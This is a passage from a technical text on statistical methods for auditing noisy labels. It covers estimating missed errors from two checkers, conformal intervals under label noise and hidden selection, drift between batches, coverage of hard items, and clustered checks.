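Without planted items, one can estimate the number of errors by comparing two checkers. Suppose A and B examine the same 2,000 labels, make no false alarms and find 100 errors each, 70 of them in common. B found 70 percent of A's errors, so if the two miss errors independently, B finds about 70 percent of all errors, and there are about 143 in total. False alarms add more unknowns. To handle them, *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) uses a classical solution by Hui and Walter, which compares two groups of items with different error rates. Each group supplies three independent frequencies, and the six together are enough to determine the error rate in each group and each checker's rates of missed errors and false alarms.

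Both calculations fail if the checkers share blind spots. If A and B find the same 100 errors and miss the same 43, comparing their results suggests that they missed nothing. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) concludes that without independence, a panel of models gives only a range for the quantity of interest, and that setting the range requires outside evidence of the models' accuracy. Planted errors can supply that evidence.

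### Noisy truths in intervals and gates

In the grade version, wrong checks can make the intervals too wide or too narrow. Suppose the overseer's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points and the checkers add independent errors with a standard deviation of 5. The differences between their grades then have a standard deviation of 11.2, and the 90 percent interval has a half-width of 18.4 points instead of 16.4. This wider interval covers 93 percent of the true grades.

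But if checkers see the overseer's grade first and record a grade 30 percent closer to it than the true grade is, every error looks 30 percent smaller. The half-width falls to 11.5 points, and coverage is only 75 percent. Allowing for hidden selection doesn't fix this. At Γ = 3, the marginal procedure would give unchecked grades an interval of plus or minus 17.6 points, which could cover as few as 76 percent of them. Hiding the overseer's grade from the checkers prevents this bias.

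Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, found that label noise can raise or lower coverage. When they calibrated on photograph labels from single annotators, who were wrong about 5 percent of the time, sets with a 90 percent target covered the majority label about 93 percent of the time. Noise usually spreads the scores out, so they consider correction unnecessary in most cases. Coverage fell below the target in simulations where the noise pulled values towards their average or relabelled the rarest class as the most common one. These exceptions matter especially for an overseer, because checkers who see the proposed label or miss rare errors produce similar noise.

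For labels with many classes, Xi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction*, give a formula for the effect of replacing a share ε of the true labels with random ones. Apart from a term that shrinks over time, coverage exceeds the target by at most

[ε / (1 − ε)] · (1 − α − average share of classes in the set).

A random label rarely falls inside a small set, so noise makes the sets larger. With 15 percent noise on ImageNet and a 90 percent target, the average set had 171 classes. After correction it had 13, and coverage was within 0.2 points of the target.

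Such corrections require knowing the noise level. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) uses it to subtract the random labels' contribution from the observed coverage. *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025) does something similar for numerical values and shows that assuming too much noise makes the intervals too short, so a low estimate of the noise is safer.

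If the pattern of noise is unknown but affects at most a share ε of the checks, raising the coverage target by ε is enough, as it is for a total variation limit on hidden selection. Einbinder and colleagues state this rule, but the printed formula has the sign reversed. With ε = 3 percent, the half-width of a 90 percent interval is 18.1 points. The same noise widens the interval much more when there is hidden selection. For unchecked grades at Γ = 3, the PAC procedure allows 3.3 percent of the checked errors to lie beyond the cut-off. If wrong checks could hide 3 percent, only 0.3 percent of the recorded errors may lie beyond it, and the half-width rises from 21.3 to about 29 points, before allowing for sampling error.

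Some checkers can give only a range, such as "between 60 and 80". *Predictive Inference with Weak Supervision* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) proves that if every range is at least 20 points long, intervals guaranteed to cover the truth 90 percent of the time must be at least 18 points long on average.

Yu, Wei and Jing (2026), in *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses*, show that random label flips make a gate stricter than necessary because they add false errors to the count, while missed errors make it too lenient. If checkers miss 30 percent of errors at every confidence level, their theorem gives a limit of 7.1 percent for a nominal target of 5 percent. To correct for the noise, they multiply each recorded error by the ratio of the true error rate to the recorded one for items with the same features, which is 1/0.7 in this example.

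The method doesn't allow for hidden selection. Combining it with an allowance for hidden selection at Γ = 3 lowers the maximum error rate among checked labels in the admitted region from 1.67 percent to 5 × 0.7 / 3 = 1.17 percent. In the running case, this raises the confidence threshold from 90 to 95 and reduces the number of admitted labels from 6,400 to 5,200. If checkers miss 80 percent of the errors above that threshold, as a model with the overseer's blind spots might, up to 13.8 percent of the admitted labels could still be wrong.

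### When the pipeline changes

The overseer's old error rate may not apply to new answers from a student trained on the admitted labels. Reviewers also learn where errors used to be and change what they check. Both the check rate and Γ can therefore drift. One reason to expect Γ to rise is that a student that learns from errors the checkers missed may produce more errors of that kind.

Changes in the check rate can be seen in the log. If people check 30 percent of one batch and 10 percent of the next, pooling the checks repeats the mistake of ignoring answer length, so the batch should be one of the recorded features. But Γ can change without affecting the log. If one batch is like the earlier possible world with 10 percent wrong labels and the next is like the one with 20 percent, their logs look the same, even though the required Γ has risen from 2.25 to 4.75.

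The checked error rate can also raise a false alarm. If reviewers get better at spotting errors and check 40 percent of the wrong labels instead of 20 percent, the error rate among checked labels rises from 5 to 10 percent even though the overseer is as accurate as before.

| Comparison between batches | What it can reveal | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each kind of answer that gets a check | A change in the check rate | Whether Γ has changed |
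| Error rate among checked labels | That something has changed | Whether the overseer or the selection changed |
| Planted labels with known truth | A change in the miss rate or in how checkers choose | How checkers treat new kinds of errors |
| Random audit of each batch | A change in the error rate of unchecked labels | Small changes, unless the audit is large |

Planted labels can measure selection if reviewers choose freely whether to check them. Suppose the developer plants 200 wrong and 200 right labels, and reviewers check 20 of the wrong ones and 42 of the right ones. The odds of a check are then 2.4 times as high for right labels as for wrong ones, with a 95 percent interval of about 1.3 to 4.2. This odds ratio is a Rosenbaum ratio, and it applies only to errors like the planted ones.

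A model that checks labels also needs retesting, because a miss rate measured one month may be out of date the next. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which tests how models apply eligibility rules, reports that several results changed within six weeks with the same prompts and test setup.

If only the overseer's error rate changes, an old measurement of the checkers remains useful. Suppose a judge catches 70 percent of errors without false alarms. At a 5 percent error rate it flags 3.5 percent of labels, which is 1.5 points too low. If the error rate rises to 20 percent, it flags 14 percent. Adding the old gap gives 15.5 percent, while dividing by 0.7 gives the correct 20 percent. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend the second kind of correction for this reason. It still fails if the new errors are harder to spot, as Zhu and colleagues found they were in answers written after preference training.

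For grades, adaptive conformal inference adjusts the cut-off after every check. In the version that Xi and colleagues describe, each miss raises the cut-off by η(1 − α) and each hit lowers it by ηα, where η is a step size. With η = 1 point and a 90 percent target, the cut-off rises by 0.9 points after a miss and falls by 0.1 after a hit, so in the long run about one check in ten is a miss. This holds however the data change, but only for the items that supply the feedback, so the developer should update the cut-off only with items chosen by lottery.

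Random audits need enough labels to detect a change in the error rate. If the rate rises from 5 to 10 percent between two batches, the difference is about 2.3 standard errors with 300 audited labels per batch, but only 1.4 with 100.

### Coverage of hard items

A 90 percent interval can cover far fewer than 90 percent of the hard items. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 answers are easy to grade and 1,000 are hard. The overseer's errors have a standard deviation of 8.4 points on easy answers and 27.4 on hard ones. An interval of plus or minus 16.4 points covers 95 percent of the easy answers and 45 percent of the hard ones, so overall coverage is 90 percent.

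If the log records difficulty for every answer, the developer can calibrate easy and hard answers separately. The intervals are then plus or minus 14 points for easy answers and plus or minus 45 for hard ones. This restores 90 percent coverage in each group if checks within it are random. It doesn't make the overseer better at grading hard answers, and the interval for those answers may be so wide that their labels shouldn't be used.

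The results are much worse if checkers avoid hard answers. Suppose only 40 of the 2,000 checks are on hard answers. Without hidden selection, 40 checks are enough for a finite interval, but its coverage typically varies by 4 or 5 percentage points between logs. At Γ = 2, the marginal procedure has to use the largest of the 40 errors as the half-width, which is typically about 65 points. At Γ = 3, it needs at least 81 checks for a finite interval, so with only 40 the interval covers the whole scale. A random audit of 100 hard answers would bring the half-width back to about 45 points. Grouping can't help if nobody checks hard answers.

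Finer groups require more checks, because each group has to meet the minimum. With 2,000 checks and Γ = 3, at most 24 groups can be supported, and only if the checks are spread evenly among them.

Grouping also depends on recognising hard answers in advance. If only half of them are recognisable from the log, the other 500 go into the easy group. That group's interval is plus or minus 15 points and covers 42 percent of those 500, slightly fewer than without grouping.

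One way to recognise hard items without knowing the correct answers is to compute a risk score from a panel of models, as Ba and colleagues do. Their score uses the models' uncertainty, how far each model departs from the others and, where available, whether the models' verdicts change when the prompt changes. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, the panel was wrong on 23 percent of all items but only 6 percent of the half with the lowest risk scores, which implies about 40 percent for the other half. A developer could use such a score to form groups or to decide where to audit more heavily, but the low-risk group would still include some confident errors that all the models share.

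### Items that are not independent

Split conformal prediction and the confidence limits for error rates treat each check as a separate piece of evidence. If the 2,000 checked answers come from 400 prompts with five near-copies each, an overseer that misunderstands one copy will probably misunderstand the others. Survey statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size,

n / (1 + (k − 1)r),

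where k is the number of items per cluster and r is the correlation between errors in the same cluster. With k = 5 and r = 0.5, the 2,000 checks are worth about 667 independent ones. The upper confidence limit for the checked error rate rises from 5.9 to about 6.6 percent, and the overall limit at Γ = 3 rises from 15.1 to 16.8 percent. An audit can suffer more. If 300 audited labels without an error are really 60 prompts copied five times, with identical results for all copies, the upper limit is 5 percent instead of 1 percent.

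Labels that share a reviewer form larger clusters, so even a weak correlation matters. If four reviewers check 500 labels each and r is 0.01, their 2,000 checks give only about as much information as 330 independent ones. r would be that high if the share of labels called wrong varied between reviewers with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, which is plausible when some are stricter than others. Giving the same four people more labels would hardly help, because the uncertainty comes mostly from having so few reviewers.

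If errors in the 400 prompts were independent, about nine prompts would have two or more wrong copies. A much larger number means that copies of the same prompt tend to be wrong together. To check for dependence in reviewers' errors, the developer can assign some labels to two people. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates labelling errors into parts due to the item, the annotator and everything else, which shows whether to add items or reviewers.

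The simplest remedy for copied prompts is to keep one random answer per prompt. That leaves 400 checks, well above the minimum of 81 at Γ = 3. To use all 2,000, the developer can compute confidence limits by resampling whole prompts instead of single answers. Copies of one prompt should also stay on the same side of any split between fitting and calibration. Otherwise the predictor is fitted to near-copies of the calibration items, and its errors on them look smaller than they will be on new prompts.
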